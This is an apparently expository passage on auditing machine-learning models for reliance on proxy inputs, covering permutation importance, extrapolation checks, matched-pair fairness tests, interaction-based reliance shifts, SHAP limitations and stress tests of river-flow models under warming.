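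They also trained random forests on data of this kind, with 200 cases and a correlation of 0.9. Among the training cases, the forests' predictions followed the relevant input. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other is low, the predictions also changed with the irrelevant input, so permutation importance overstated its importance.

A larger simulation had ten inputs with known coefficients, and only the first two inputs were correlated. Without that correlation, random forests, neural networks and linear models all ranked the inputs correctly. With a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked them correctly, but the forests and networks ranked the first two above three others with the same coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. Larger datasets removed the problem when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

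Hooker and Mentch conclude that the misleading results arise only when the model is flexible and the inputs are correlated. The linear models did well partly because the true rule in the simulation was also linear. They could also learn from some independent variation in each input, which the heating data lack.

### Remedies that need another fit

Hooker and Mentch recommend measures that keep the test cases close to the data. A tester can draw new values of an input from its distribution given all the others, which requires a model of that distribution. The tester can also remove or shuffle the input and then retrain the predictive model. In Hooker and Mentch's simulations, these methods ranked the inputs in the same order. On real hourly bicycle rental data, temperature ranked high on a random forest's standard permutation measure but low when they shuffled the column and retrained.

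These remedies can show whether accurate predictions require a proxy, but they don't measure how much a given model relies on it, which is what an auditor needs to know. Suppose the energy supplier uses model B. A tester who removes latitude and retrains gets an equally accurate model based on temperature, so latitude appears to have no importance, even though model B depends only on latitude. Latitude also gets no importance under conditional draws. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch show that importance under conditional draws is proportional to the input's squared coefficient times the variance it has left once the other inputs are known, and latitude has none left once temperature is known.

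In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) also attribute the flaws of unrestricted shuffling to extrapolation, and they propose three replacements. Two, conditional model reliance and a version of knockoffs, replace an input with values that preserve its correlations with the other inputs. The third is a restricted form of accumulated local effects plots. Such a plot divides an input's range into narrow intervals, moves each case only to the edges of its own interval, and adds up the average changes in the prediction. For latitude, the plot would rise by 3 per degree under model B, by 1.5 under C and not at all under A. It is better suited to testing reliance than conditional draws because it distinguishes the three models without moving any house far from the data.

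### When behaviour off the data matters

A model's behaviour far from its training data matters whenever people will use the model in the conditions that the edit describes. Model B predicts 60 for a house at latitude 50 on a 5-degree day. If such a day comes, the supplier will buy energy based on that prediction, and its bill will be the same whether the error came from learning the wrong rule or from extrapolating badly. This is why hydrologists test river-flow models with air warmer than any in their records. For models that will run on a changed population, Loftus and colleagues similarly suggest building the causal model from what people know about the new conditions.

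The objection is weaker when the edited cases will never occur. Shuffling a column may create a record of a pregnant man, but a hospital will never use its model on such a patient, so a strange prediction there does no harm. A large response to impossible cases could also distract auditors from a smaller one that affects real patients.

The wording of the finding also matters. The tester can truthfully report that "this model predicts 60 for a 5-degree day at latitude 50," however far that day is from the data. "The model has learned that latitude drives demand" is a stronger claim, and a tree may predict 60 only because it happened to split on latitude. Another copy, trained with a different random seed, might split on temperature and predict 45.

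### Checking data support

Checking that each edited value lies within the range of the training data is easy but not enough. The warmed house passes this check because the data contain many houses at latitude 50 and many 5-degree days, but not the two together.

A better check is to predict the edited input from the other inputs, using the training data, and see how far the new value falls from the prediction. If temperatures at a given latitude typically vary by 4 degrees, a 5-degree warming is 1.25 times the usual variation and a 12-degree warming is three times. In their simulation, Hooker and Mentch drew individual curves as solid lines only within two standard deviations of the expected value, so readers could see which part the data supported. They warn against averaging only the solid parts. In the heating data, that would compare cold northern houses with warm southern ones, making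 even model B appear to respond to temperature.

A tester can also measure how far an edited case is from its neighbours in the data. Gemou and colleagues searched for small edits that change a classifier's decision, and measured, in the network's internal representation, the distance from each edited case to the 20th-nearest example of the target class. This let them distinguish edited cases near real examples from those in sparse regions. Results were similar with the 5th, 10th or 50th neighbour.

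For tabular data, the tester can put all inputs on a common scale and measure how far each edited case is from its neighbours, then do the same for unedited held-out cases. The tester should flag an edited case that is further from its neighbours than 95 percent of the unedited cases are from theirs. With 50 inputs, however, an odd value in one of them hardly changes the total distance, so it is best to also check the edited value against a prediction from the other inputs.

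Finally, the tester can retrain the model several times with different random seeds and compare the copies' predictions for the edited cases. Wide disagreement shows that the data do not determine the answer. Close agreement is weaker evidence that they do, because the training method can also produce it. Lightly penalised ridge regression, for example, returns something very close to model C every time.

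A tester can also use these checks to choose the size of an edit, starting with well-supported edits and then making them larger while recording the support at each step. Extrapolation is an unlikely explanation if the model already responds too weakly to 1 degree of warming, but a more likely one if it goes wrong only at 12 degrees.

### Swapping in another case's location

The location test in *Quantizing Space and Time* takes its false locations from other cases. The researchers suspected a shortcut because the pretrained model they started from had learned from location data as well as satellite images.

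The test used 200 images. For each image, the model generated hourly temperatures with the true coordinates and then with each of 50 randomly chosen false ones. The researchers calculated the mean squared error of each output against weather records. They then averaged the increase in error from true to false coordinates, first over the 50 swaps and then over the 200 images. If the model relied on location, false coordinates should have made its temperatures less accurate.

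The paper gives only a 95 percent confidence interval for the average increase, from −0.158 to 4.31. Because this includes zero, the researchers report no significant evidence that the model uses location. But the interval also includes an increase of 4, and the model's squared error on daily mean temperatures was about 21. If the two figures are on the same scale, false locations could be raising the error by as much as a fifth. To support a claim that the model doesn't rely on location, a tester would have to decide beforehand how large an increase would be harmless, then find that the whole interval is below that threshold.

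Besides changes that cancel out between images, an average near zero could hide reliance on location in two ways.

1. **The effect may be concentrated.** If the error rose by 20 for 10 of the 200 images and stayed the same for the rest, the average increase would be 1, well inside the reported interval.
2. **The error can stay the same while the output changes.** Suppose the true temperature is 15 degrees, and the model gives 17 with the true location and 13 with a false one. The squared error is 4 both times, but the location has moved the output by 4 degrees.

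The test already produces a score for each image, so looking at all 200 scores would reveal many effects that cancel out across images or are concentrated in a few of them. Measuring the change in the generated temperatures, as well as the change in error, would detect cases where the temperatures change but the error stays the same.

Random swaps can also create strange combinations, such as an image of snowfields with coordinates in the Sahara. A model might ignore location when it conflicts with the image but use it when the image is ambiguous. Swapping in coordinates from places that look similar but have somewhat different climates would test this more fairly.

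### Matching people with real people

Unrealistic cases are especially a problem when the edited input is a person's race or sex. In credit decisions, the obvious test is to change the protected attribute and keep everything else the same. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, object that zip codes are correlated with race because of segregation, and that some jobs are held mostly by men or mostly by women. The edited applicant may therefore have a combination of traits that hardly ever occurs in the population.

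Their alternative is to compare each applicant with a real one from the other group. The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the financial inputs that may legitimately affect the decision, such as income and the ratio of debt to income, and leave out likely proxies such as zip code.
2. Put these inputs on a common scale.
3. Among people in the other group with the same recorded outcome, find the one whose financial inputs are closest.
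4. If even the closest person is too far away, leave the applicant unmatched.

The zip code and all other inputs outside the financial list come from the matched person, so they change realistically without a causal model. Popoola and Sheppard do not claim that the match shows what would have happened to the same applicant in the other group.

Real cases are also better for audits, because a developer can build a model that responds differently to unrealistic test queries than to ordinary cases.

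Popoola and Sheppard compared the decisions and the attributions within each pair. On the German Credit dataset, an ordinary neural network gave about 68 percent of people the same decision as their match but with substantially different attributions. Three methods for equalising outcomes between the sexes raised this share to around 90 percent. Training the network to give matched people similar attributions lowered it to about 17 percent. On US mortgage records from 2024, the same training reduced the share from about 51 percent to 1 percent.

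These differences probably do not all reflect unequal treatment. Two matched people still have somewhat different finances, so even a model that treats both groups identically can produce different attributions for them, as Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge. In their synthetic data, outcomes depended only on financial inputs, yet an ordinary network put 39 percent of people in the "same decision, different attributions" category. A placebo comparison, using pairs matched in the same way within one group, would help. If those pairs differed almost as much, imperfect matching would explain most of the result.

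Which inputs are matched also determines what the test can find. For German Credit, Popoola and Sheppard matched on age, number of dependents, and loan details. For a census dataset on income, they matched on occupation, although they mention that some occupations are demographically imbalanced. Matching makes these inputs nearly equal within each pair, so the test is unlikely to detect a model that uses them as proxies for sex. Matching on the recorded outcome is also a problem, because lenders observe repayment only for the people they approved.

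A matched pair usually differs in several inputs at once, so a tester can't tell which one caused a gap between the two predictions. To find out, the tester can copy the match's values into the original applicant's record one input at a time and note when the prediction changes. The first and last records belong to real people, but the ones in between may be unrealistic, and the order of copying can affect how much each input appears to matter.

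## Measuring whether dependence on the proxy has shifted

Models A, B and C each rely on latitude to the same extent at every temperature. A more flexible model can use temperature on ordinary days and latitude on unusual ones, so a tester who measures only on ordinary days will miss its reliance on latitude. Model D, for example, predicts 60 − 3t, as model A does, when the temperature is within 3 degrees of 50 − l, the usual value for the latitude. Otherwise it predicts 3l − 90, as model B does.

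The table shows the effect of changing a house's latitude from 50 to 52, first on a 0-degree day and then on a 5-degree day.

| Model | l = 50, t = 0 | l = 52, t = 0 | Latitude effect at t = 0 | l = 50, t = 5 | l = 52, t = 5 | Latitude effect at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 66 | 6 | 60 | 66 | 6 |
| C | 60 | 63 | 3 | 52.5 | 55.5 | 3 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 66 | 6 |

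Only D's reliance on latitude shifts. A tester who changed latitude only on the cold day would mistake D for model A, because neither model's prediction changes. A tester who only warmed the house would mistake D for model B, because both keep predicting 60. To recognise D, the tester has to measure its reliance on latitude before and after the warming.

### The four predictions

Let x be the correlated input and z the proxy, and let x′ and z′ be their edited values. With all other inputs fixed, the reliance shift is

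f(x′, z′) − f(x′, z) − f(x, z′) + f(x, z).

For model D, the terms are:

- **f(x, z) = 60**, the prediction for the original house.
- **f(x, z′) = 60**, the prediction after changing only latitude.
- **f(x′, z) = 60**, the prediction after changing only temperature, as in an ordinary what-if test.
- **f(x′, z′) = 66**, the prediction after changing both.

The formula subtracts reliance before the warming, f(x, z′) − f(x, z) = 0, from reliance after it, f(x′, z′) − f(x′, z) = 6. The fourth case is 7 degrees warmer than usual for its latitude, so it needs the closest check that the data contain similar cases.

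The same formula is a standard way to detect an interaction, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. If a model is a sum g(x) + h(z), every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the result is zero. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) proves that a non-zero result means the two inputs interact.

A result of zero is weaker evidence, because it covers only the four points tested. For model D, the shift is 0 when the house is warmed by 1 degree, 12 at 2 degrees, 15 at 3 degrees, and 6 at 4 degrees or more. The shifts of 12 and 15 occur because a house 2 or 3 degrees warmer than usual still falls under D's temperature rule at latitude 50 but not at latitude 52, so changing the latitude also changes whether the rule applies. Testing several sizes of edit shows this pattern, whereas testing a single size could give any of the four values.

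A report of the shift also needs to include the two reliance figures it comes from. If reliance goes from 3 to −3, the shift is −6, although the model depends on the proxy as strongly as before, in the opposite direction. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, gives a case where two opposite kinds of logic produce the same interaction value. Suppose one lender approves anyone who has savings or a guarantor, and another requires both. A guarantor stops mattering when savings are added at the first lender and when they are removed at the second, so the shift is −1 in both cases. Oh calls the guarantor "redundant" in the first case and "gated" in the second. Readers can tell the two apart if they see both pairs of reliance figures and the edit that produced each pair.

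### When a shift is legitimate

A shift in a model's reliance on an input can be correct, because the real effect of one input can depend on another. Under the heating rule with the daylight term, an extra 2 degrees of latitude adds 1 kilowatt-hour on a 0-degree day. It should add nothing on a 25-degree day, when the house needs no heating at any latitude. The correct shift as the temperature rises from 0 to 25 degrees is therefore −1 kilowatt-hour, and a model whose reliance on latitude stayed the same would be wrong.

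The tester's card therefore needs an extra row for the shift due. Between 0 and 5 degrees the house needs heating throughout, and the effects of heat loss and daylight add up, so the shift due is 0 and D's shift of 6 is a failure. The shift due is harder to judge in other subjects. In a model of medical-insurance costs, Oh found that smoking had a large effect on its own, plus an interaction with the other inputs that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. Smoking may really cost insurers more when the customer is obese, but someone who knows the claims data would have to confirm that.

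The scale of the output can also create a shift. Many classifiers add up the contributions of their inputs as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and convert the total to a probability p. A proxy that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 percent to 73 percent, but one of 95 percent only to 98 percent. If the edit to the correlated input takes an applicant from 50 to 95 percent, the reliance shift is about −20 percentage points in probability and zero in log-odds. Probability is the better scale when people act on the probability itself, while log-odds are better for checking whether the model combines the two inputs in an unusual way.

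### Testing many houses

For a whole dataset, the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the houses, the two edits and the shift due before running anything. Here, the tester takes 200 held-out houses, adds 5 degrees to the temperature and adds 2 degrees to the latitude.
2. Run the model on all four versions of each house, which takes 800 predictions.
3. For each house, calculate reliance before the warming, reliance after it, and the difference.
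4. Average the differences, then average their absolute values.
5. Draw 200 houses at random with replacement, recalculate the averages, and repeat a few thousand times. The middle 95 percent of the results is the confidence interval.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with a placebo change in place of the warming.
7. Repeat them on a planted control.
8. Split the results by subgroup.

The subtraction in step 3 happens within each house, so differences between houses cancel out. If one house contributes several edits, the resampling in step 5 should keep them together. Otherwise the interval will be too narrow, because the edits will be treated as if they came from different houses.

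The absolute values in step 4 keep rises and falls from cancelling out. Oh reports the average absolute interaction for this reason, and *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks* (2026) uses it as its main measure of strength. However, absolute values also keep noise from cancelling out, so it adds to the average. Tree-based models' predictions change in steps, and Oh notes that an individual four-way difference can be non-zero even when the feature acts additively. An average absolute shift above zero is therefore weak evidence by itself that dependence on the proxy has shifted.

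To judge whether a shift in latitude's effect is large, the tester can compare it with the shift after a placebo change, which alters an input that should not affect latitude's effect, such as the customer's billing date. If placebo changes produce an average absolute shift of 0.8, then a shift of 1 after the warming is weak evidence that dependence has shifted, and a shift of 6 is strong evidence. For systems with random outputs, the tester can also rerun the unchanged input. This doesn't help with a deterministic model, which gives the same output each time.

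Planted controls check that the test can find a shift when there is one. A simple control adds 0.1 × t × l to the model's output, which raises every house's shift by exactly 0.1 × 5 × 2 = 1. If the measured increase differs from 1, the system may be rounding its predictions or one of the edits may not be reaching the model.

A second type of control is to train a model on data with a known interaction. This is more realistic, but a failure is harder to interpret because the model may not have learned the interaction. Oh ran both types. Oh's method found all the interactions and no false ones when applied directly to the formulas that generated the data. On models fitted to the data, 86 to 91 percent of the pairs it ranked highest were real interactions, compared with 91 to 95 percent for specialised interaction measures.

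To see why step 8 matters, suppose the model treats 150 detached houses as model A does and 50 flats as model D does, and every home starts at the usual temperature for its latitude. The average shift is 1.5, with an interval of about 1.1 to 1.9. Splitting the results by home type gives an average shift of 0 for the detached houses and 6 for the flats. Testing 20 subgroups at the 5 percent level will produce about one false alarm, so the tester should name the subgroups in advance and correct for multiple tests.

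### What SHAP values make of the same models

Many teams already calculate SHAP values and could compare them before and after an edit. SHAP values explain how the model's prediction for a case differs from its prediction for a background case, or from its average prediction over many background cases. The calculation switches the inputs one at a time from their background values to the case's values, in every possible order. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that input is switched.

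With two inputs there are only two orders. If the background is (x, z) and the case is (x′, z′), the proxy's SHAP value is

½[f(x, z′) − f(x, z)] + ½[f(x′, z′) − f(x′, z)],

which is the average of reliance before the edit and reliance after it. The next table explains the house at latitude 52 on a 5-degree day, against a background of latitude 50 and 0 degrees.

| Model | SHAP value, latitude | SHAP value, temperature | Interaction value | Latitude without the interaction |
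|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 3 | −7.5 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Latitude gets 3 under both C and D, although C always relies on it to the same extent and D relies on it only on the warm day. On eight real datasets, Oh likewise found that 45 to 57 percent of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels for how each feature acts.

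*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) introduced SHAP interaction values, which do separate C from D. They are based on how much one input's SHAP value changes depending on whether the other input is present. With two inputs, each receives half of the reliance shift, so latitude and temperature each get 3 under model D. Subtracting the interaction from latitude's SHAP value leaves its main effect, which is 0 for D and 3 for C.

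Comparing ordinary SHAP values before and after understates the shift here. For the house at latitude 52, D's latitude value rises from 0 on the cold day to 3 on the warm day, although reliance rises by 6, because half of the SHAP value still comes from the background temperature. If the background day were 5 degrees instead of 0, the values would be 3 on the cold day and 6 on the warm day. The cold house would then appear to depend on latitude, even though neither the house nor the model had changed.

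Expressing attributions as shares of the absolute total causes a worse error. Under model C, latitude's SHAP value is 3 on both days. On the cold day, temperature matches the background and has a value of 0, so latitude's share is 100 percent. On the warm day, temperature's value is −7.5, and latitude's share falls to 3/10.5, or 29 percent. In a chart of these shares, warming the house would appear to have made the model much less dependent on latitude, though its dependence had not changed.

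### Treating location as one input

Latitude is rarely the only input that describes location. In a guide to shapviz, an R package for plotting SHAP values, ModelOriented explains that the effect of latitude alone is often uninformative because latitude interacts and correlates strongly with the other geographic inputs. In an example with Miami house sales, ModelOriented adds up the SHAP values of all the geographic inputs and maps the total.

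*GeoShapley* (Li, 2023) builds this grouping into the calculation. It adds and removes the coordinates together, as a single "player" in the game-theory terms that SHAP uses. It then splits each prediction into a base value, the effect of location, the effect of each other input, and the interaction between location and each other input. Of these, the interactions are relevant to whether dependence on the proxy has shifted. In a model of house prices around Seattle, location lowered the predicted price by up to 43 percent or raised it by up to 123 percent. The interactions with location were weaker, but the effect of a house's age depended somewhat on where the house was.

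Li calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling the training data, retraining the model and recalculating the values. These intervals measure how much the results vary between models that the same procedure might produce. The heating test instead keeps the model fixed and resamples the houses, so its intervals apply only to that model. An auditor of a deployed system usually needs intervals like those in the heating test.

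Li wrote a formula with known location effects on a grid of 2,500 points to test GeoShapley. The method matched the true effects when applied to the formula itself. For models trained on data from the formula, it produced nearly perfect maps of the effects with a neural network and noisy ones with a random forest, which was also less accurate.

Kiv (2026), in *Do Location Encoders Capture Spatial Effects?*, ran a similar check on models that receive coordinates as eight numbers produced by a program called an encoder. When the raw coordinates were also available, the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.92 or better with the true ones in nearly every global test. But a high correlation shows only that the estimates follow the right pattern, not that they are the right size. In a variant with a curved effect added, the three best encoders recovered 93 to 96 percent of the true range of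 one location effect, and the others recovered 76 to 87 percent. A tester who wants to measure the size of a shift should therefore also check the size of the estimates on the planted control.

An earlier version of the experiments in Kiv's study also had a bug that such checks can expose. One encoder gave every place on Earth the same eight numbers. A model that also received the raw coordinates could get location information from them, so good results would not have shown that the encoder was working. Removing the coordinates tests the encoder on its own.

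In *Geo-SMILE*, Mohammadi and Aslansefat (2026) move groups of cases to the coordinates of randomly chosen other areas, keep all non-location inputs fixed, and measure how the average prediction changes. They then summarise the responses with a linear model, which captured 84 to 91 percent of the variation in new trials. To measure whether reliance on location has shifted, a tester could skip the linear summary, relocate the same cases before and after editing another input, and compare the changes in prediction.

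Developers can also rule out some shifts in advance by limiting which inputs can interact. In its guide, ModelOriented trains the Miami model with a constraint that lets geographic inputs interact only with each other. The effect of location on the predicted log price then cannot depend on house size, so a test that found it changing with house size would point to an error in the test.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Nonlinear Relationships and Spatial Heterogeneity of Influencing Factors*, applied GeoShapley to road crashes in Florida and found high location effects in Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Jacksonville. They also recommend measures such as traffic calming in compact neighbourhoods. GeoShapley measures effects in the model, so the recommendations need support from other evidence.

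### How much attributions move by themselves

With many inputs, SHAP has too many combinations to try them all. Fifteen inputs already give 32,768, so KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version, usually tries a random sample. Its values can then differ between runs on the same case. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found widespread disagreement between runs under fixed conditions, even for predictions the model was confident about.

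Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured this noise and used it as a placebo. Patel trained a random forest to predict whether people in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000, then kept the model fixed and replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. For the same 120 people, Patel compared attributions from KernelSHAP and from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one case. Patel also reran each method on unchanged data and used the resulting movement in age's attribution as that method's noise floor.

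SHAP's attributions changed by 2.4 to 59 times the noise floor under all six ways of banding age. LIME's changes exceeded the floor under only two. Without the floor, all six LIME results would have looked like effects of the banding. The comparison is slightly uneven because the banded and exact versions shared random draws and the reruns did not. Where a LIME result fell below the floor, banding may therefore still have had an effect smaller than the variation between runs.

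Patel's results also show that an input's attribution can change even when the model's decision doesn't. Banding ages changed the predicted class of at most 5.8 percent of people, but between 45 and 94 percent, depending on the bands, had a large change in age's SHAP value with no change of class. The ranking of the inputs hardly changed, so a report listing only the top three would not have shown these changes. Some of the change in SHAP values was justified, because the model was receiving different ages.

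Small edits raise a similar problem. In *Assessing Explanation Fragility of SHAP using Counterfactuals*, Käsbohrer, Mair and Jiang (2026) warn that small, realistic changes can cause large shifts in attribution. They used a program called DiCE to generate plausible alternative versions of each person in four fairness datasets, kept the nearest versions, and measured how far each input's SHAP value moved. They used the same background throughout, with outputs in log-odds, and compared stability between groups of people.

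Counterfactuals make this a demanding test because they are designed to change the decision. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the background average, so some of them must change when the prediction does. But the warning still applies to before-and-after comparisons. If latitude's SHAP value changes after a 5-degree warming, the tester should check how much it changes after other edits that change the prediction by the same amount.

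### What the impossibility theorems rule out

More careful sampling would reduce the noise, but attributions also have a more basic limit. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers any attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on that input's own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for neural networks.

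The difficulty appears even in a model that receives only the temperature. Suppose it predicts 60 at 0 degrees and 0 on every background day, all of which are warm. Completeness requires temperature's attribution for the cold day to equal the difference between these predictions, so it is 60 whether the prediction rises or falls between 0 and 5 degrees.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any behaviour near a case and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both, because the model's behaviour further away can always be chosen to produce that value. They then treat reading an attribution as a test with a sensitivity (how reliably it detects the behaviour) and a specificity (how reliably it clears models without it), both for the worst case. They show that these can't add up to more than 1 for any test using only such attributions,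 so no such test can do better than a coin toss.

This result concerns worst cases, which might not arise in trained models. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and which inputs the output was sensitive to. They got the true answers by varying each input directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

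The theorems don't rule out several uses of attributions. In a linear model, attributions identify the model's behaviour. Someone who knows more about a model's structure may also be able to learn from them. In Oh's tests on known formulas, labels based on Shapley interaction values correctly described how features acted about 90% of the time. The main theorem concerns attributions for a single case, so it does not strictly cover comparing attributions before and after an edit. That comparison has a separate problem with the background, as with model D.

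The theorems show that we can't conclude from a zero attribution for latitude that the model ignores latitude near this case, or from a positive one that raising latitude would raise the prediction, though such inferences are common.

### Why direct queries settle the matter

The reliance shift is defined by four predictions, so running the model on those four cases gives its exact value and requires no background data. This takes much less compute than KernelSHAP, which needed about 60,000 predictions per explanation in Patel's study (1,500 combinations of inputs times 40 background rows).

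Direct queries answer only the question asked, so a broader question needs more of them. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many are enough to find out whether a model responds to an input anywhere within a distance δ of the case. They assume a limit L on how steeply the output can change. A response of height ε must then spread over some minimum width, and random queries will eventually land on it. For one input, n queries detect it with probability at least

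1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. The number grows quickly when several inputs change together. With ten inputs, a limit of 1, a change of 5 percent in the inputs and a response of 1 percent, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90 percent of sensitive models. Model D has a sudden jump at 3 degrees, so no such limit applies to it, and the tester has to choose edits on both sides of the jump.

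Direct edits and attributions also disagree in practice. Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues compared the two on models that judge whether a drilling prospect contains oil or gas (*A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, 2025). For each input, they counted how often changing it alone changed the decision, and how often copying its value into another case produced the desired decision. Inputs that SHAP or LIME ranked higher did not always have higher counts.

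Attributions can still help a tester decide what to query. A model with 50 inputs has 1,225 pairs, and a shift could occur in any of them. Oh reduces the work by first measuring how strongly each input interacts with all the others combined, then testing only the 66 pairs among the top 12. An input can score low in the first step because another proxy carries the same information, so a tester should also include any proxy that people already suspect.

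### A shift measured in photographs

*GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from models that guess where a photograph was taken. Such a model should use the buildings, vegetation and road signs, but it may also use people's apparent race as a proxy for place. Niccoli and colleagues took 329 photographs from seven parts of the world and used an image editor to insert a person from one of seven racial categories, keeping the true coordinates. They also varied the person's gender and clothing, producing 28 edited versions of each photograph.

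Inserting a person into the photographs made all seven models in the main comparison less accurate. GeoCLIP, which matches images to coordinates, placed 81.9 percent of the original photographs within 2,500 kilometres of the correct location, but only 55.3 percent of the edited ones.

Part of this drop occurs because the inserted person hides some of the scene, which has nothing to do with race. To measure that part, Niccoli and colleagues covered the person with a black mask and put the same mask on the original photograph. Accuracy was 72.7 percent on the masked edits and 73.4 percent on the masked originals. They also blurred the faces in the unmasked edits. Of the total drop of 26.6 points, they attribute 8.5 to the hidden scenery, 0.7 to accidental changes in the background, 8.4 to the face and 9.0 to other features of the person, such as clothing. Without these controls, a tester would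 have overstated the person's influence by about half.

The effect also varied between groups. Dressing the person in clothes associated with their group lowered GeoCLIP's accuracy by a further 15.5 points for Black people, but raised it by 0.4 points for Middle Eastern people.

GeoCLIP's guesses depended more on the inserted person when the photograph had no landmark to indicate the location. Among photographs that the model had first placed in the right region, inserting the person moved the guess out of that region in 26.0 percent of cases with a landmark and 33.2 percent without one. Among those it had first placed in the wrong region, inserting the person moved the guess to the right one in 9.2 percent of cases with a landmark and 27.1 percent without. Niccoli and colleagues report this comparison only for GeoCLIP.

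Whether this shift is a fault depends on what the model is expected to do. In ordinary photographs, people's appearance carries some information about place, so we would expect a model trained for accuracy to rely on it more when other clues are weak. In the benchmark, appearance carries no such information because every scene appears with people from all seven groups. Niccoli and colleagues hold that the person should be irrelevant, since people travel, and by that standard the model fails with or without a landmark.

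The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because the photographs with landmarks may also differ from those without in how much scenery the person hides or how hard the place is to recognise. A paired test would start with a photograph that has a landmark, edit the landmark out of a copy, and insert the same person at the same spot in both. That would give all four predictions for a single scene.

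## Results from river-flow models tested with warmer air

Hydrologists predict a river's flow from the weather over its basin, the land that drains into it. Nobody can yet measure how rivers will flow in a much warmer climate, so hydrologists run their models on records of past weather with the temperature raised and judge whether the responses make sense.

Process-based models calculate how water moves through snow, soil and groundwater, with some settings fitted to measured flows. Neural networks trained on many rivers at once usually predict past flows more accurately. The most common kind is the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads the weather one day at a time, typically for the past year, and carries a set of numbers forward as its memory. Each day it updates each number with the formula

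new value = f × old value + i × g.

Here g is new information from the day's inputs and the network's previous state. The factors f and i, both between 0 and 1, set how much of the old stored value to keep and how much of the new information to add. Training determines how the network calculates all three. A stored value might rise as snow builds up and fall as it melts, even if the training data include no measurements of snow on the ground. The network usually also receives fixed attributes of each basin, such as elevation, soil type and forest cover, because the same rain produces different flows in different places.

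### Why temperature predicts water loss

Over many years, a river carries away roughly the precipitation on its basin minus what evaporates from soil, water and plants. If 1,000 millimetres fall in a year and 600 evaporate, 400 reach the river. A 5 percent rise in evaporation would then remove another 30 millimetres, or 7.5 percent of the flow.

Evaporation depends on how much water is available and on how much the air would take up if water were unlimited. Hydrologists call the second quantity potential evapotranspiration, or evaporative demand. Much of the energy for evaporation comes from sunlight, and sunny days tend to be warm, so temperature predicts demand well. *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (Wi and Steinschneider, 2024) reports a median correlation of 0.85 between daily temperature and sunlight across 531 US basins. Climate change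 weakens this link because it raises temperatures without a matching increase in sunlight, so temperature becomes a less reliable proxy feature for sunlight, the real driver.

Two common formulas for evaporative demand differ in how much they depend on temperature:

- **Hamon's method** makes demand proportional to H × e(T)/(T + 273.2), where H is the number of daylight hours, T is the temperature in degrees Celsius and e(T) is the vapour pressure of saturated air.
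- **The Priestley–Taylor method** makes demand proportional to R × Δ(T)/(Δ(T) + γ), where R is the net energy that the surface receives from radiation, Δ(T) is the slope of e(T), and γ is nearly constant at a given air pressure.

Warming a 10-degree day to 14 degrees raises Hamon's estimate of evaporative demand by about 28 percent, but it raises the temperature term in the Priestley–Taylor formula by only about 10 percent. The formula's radiation term also increases slightly. The methods are hard to tell apart using past weather because temperature and radiation rise and fall together. In studies that compare them, temperature-based methods such as Hamon's greatly overestimate how much demand will rise as the climate warms.

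### From the direction of the response to its size

In an earlier test in 2022, Wi and Steinschneider mainly checked the direction of the response. They raised temperatures by up to 4 degrees and left precipitation unchanged. In a basin without glaciers, more water should then evaporate and less should reach the river, but an LSTM trained on 15 California basins often predicted more annual runoff. Giving the network a process-based model's output as an extra input removed some of these errors, though the benefit depended on the process-based model used. An LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States made the error less often.

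Their 2024 experiment also tested the size of the response. It used 212 basins around the Great Lakes and the Ottawa River, 141 for training and 71 for testing. It compared three LSTM-type networks with three process-based models (HBV, SAC-SMA and HYMOD). The standard LSTM received nine daily weather inputs, including evaporative demand, and 30 fixed attributes.

The networks were more accurate than the process-based models on past weather. In the test basins, the networks' median score was above 0.71 on a standard measure of fit, where 1 is perfect. The process-based models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 with settings borrowed from nearby basins.

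Wi and Steinschneider trained every model once with Hamon's demand and once with Priestley–Taylor demand, scaled so that the long-term averages nearly matched. They then added 4 degrees to every day's temperature and recalculated demand by the same method, leaving rain, sunlight, humidity and wind unchanged. This is a linked change because demand depends on temperature. After the warming, Hamon's demand was about 16 percent higher than Priestley–Taylor demand.

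A model that bases water loss on demand should therefore predict a much smaller drop in flow with the Priestley–Taylor method, while one that bases it on temperature should predict about the same drop with either method, since the warming is 4 degrees in both cases. The table shows the median drop in average flow across the training basins.

| Model | Hamon demand | Priestley–Taylor demand |
|---|---|---|
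| Three process-based models | 17–25% | 6–9% |
| Standard LSTM | within the same range | 20% |
| LSTM that conserves water | within the same range | more than the process-based models |
| LSTM that conserves water and limits losses to demand | within the same range | close to the process-based models |

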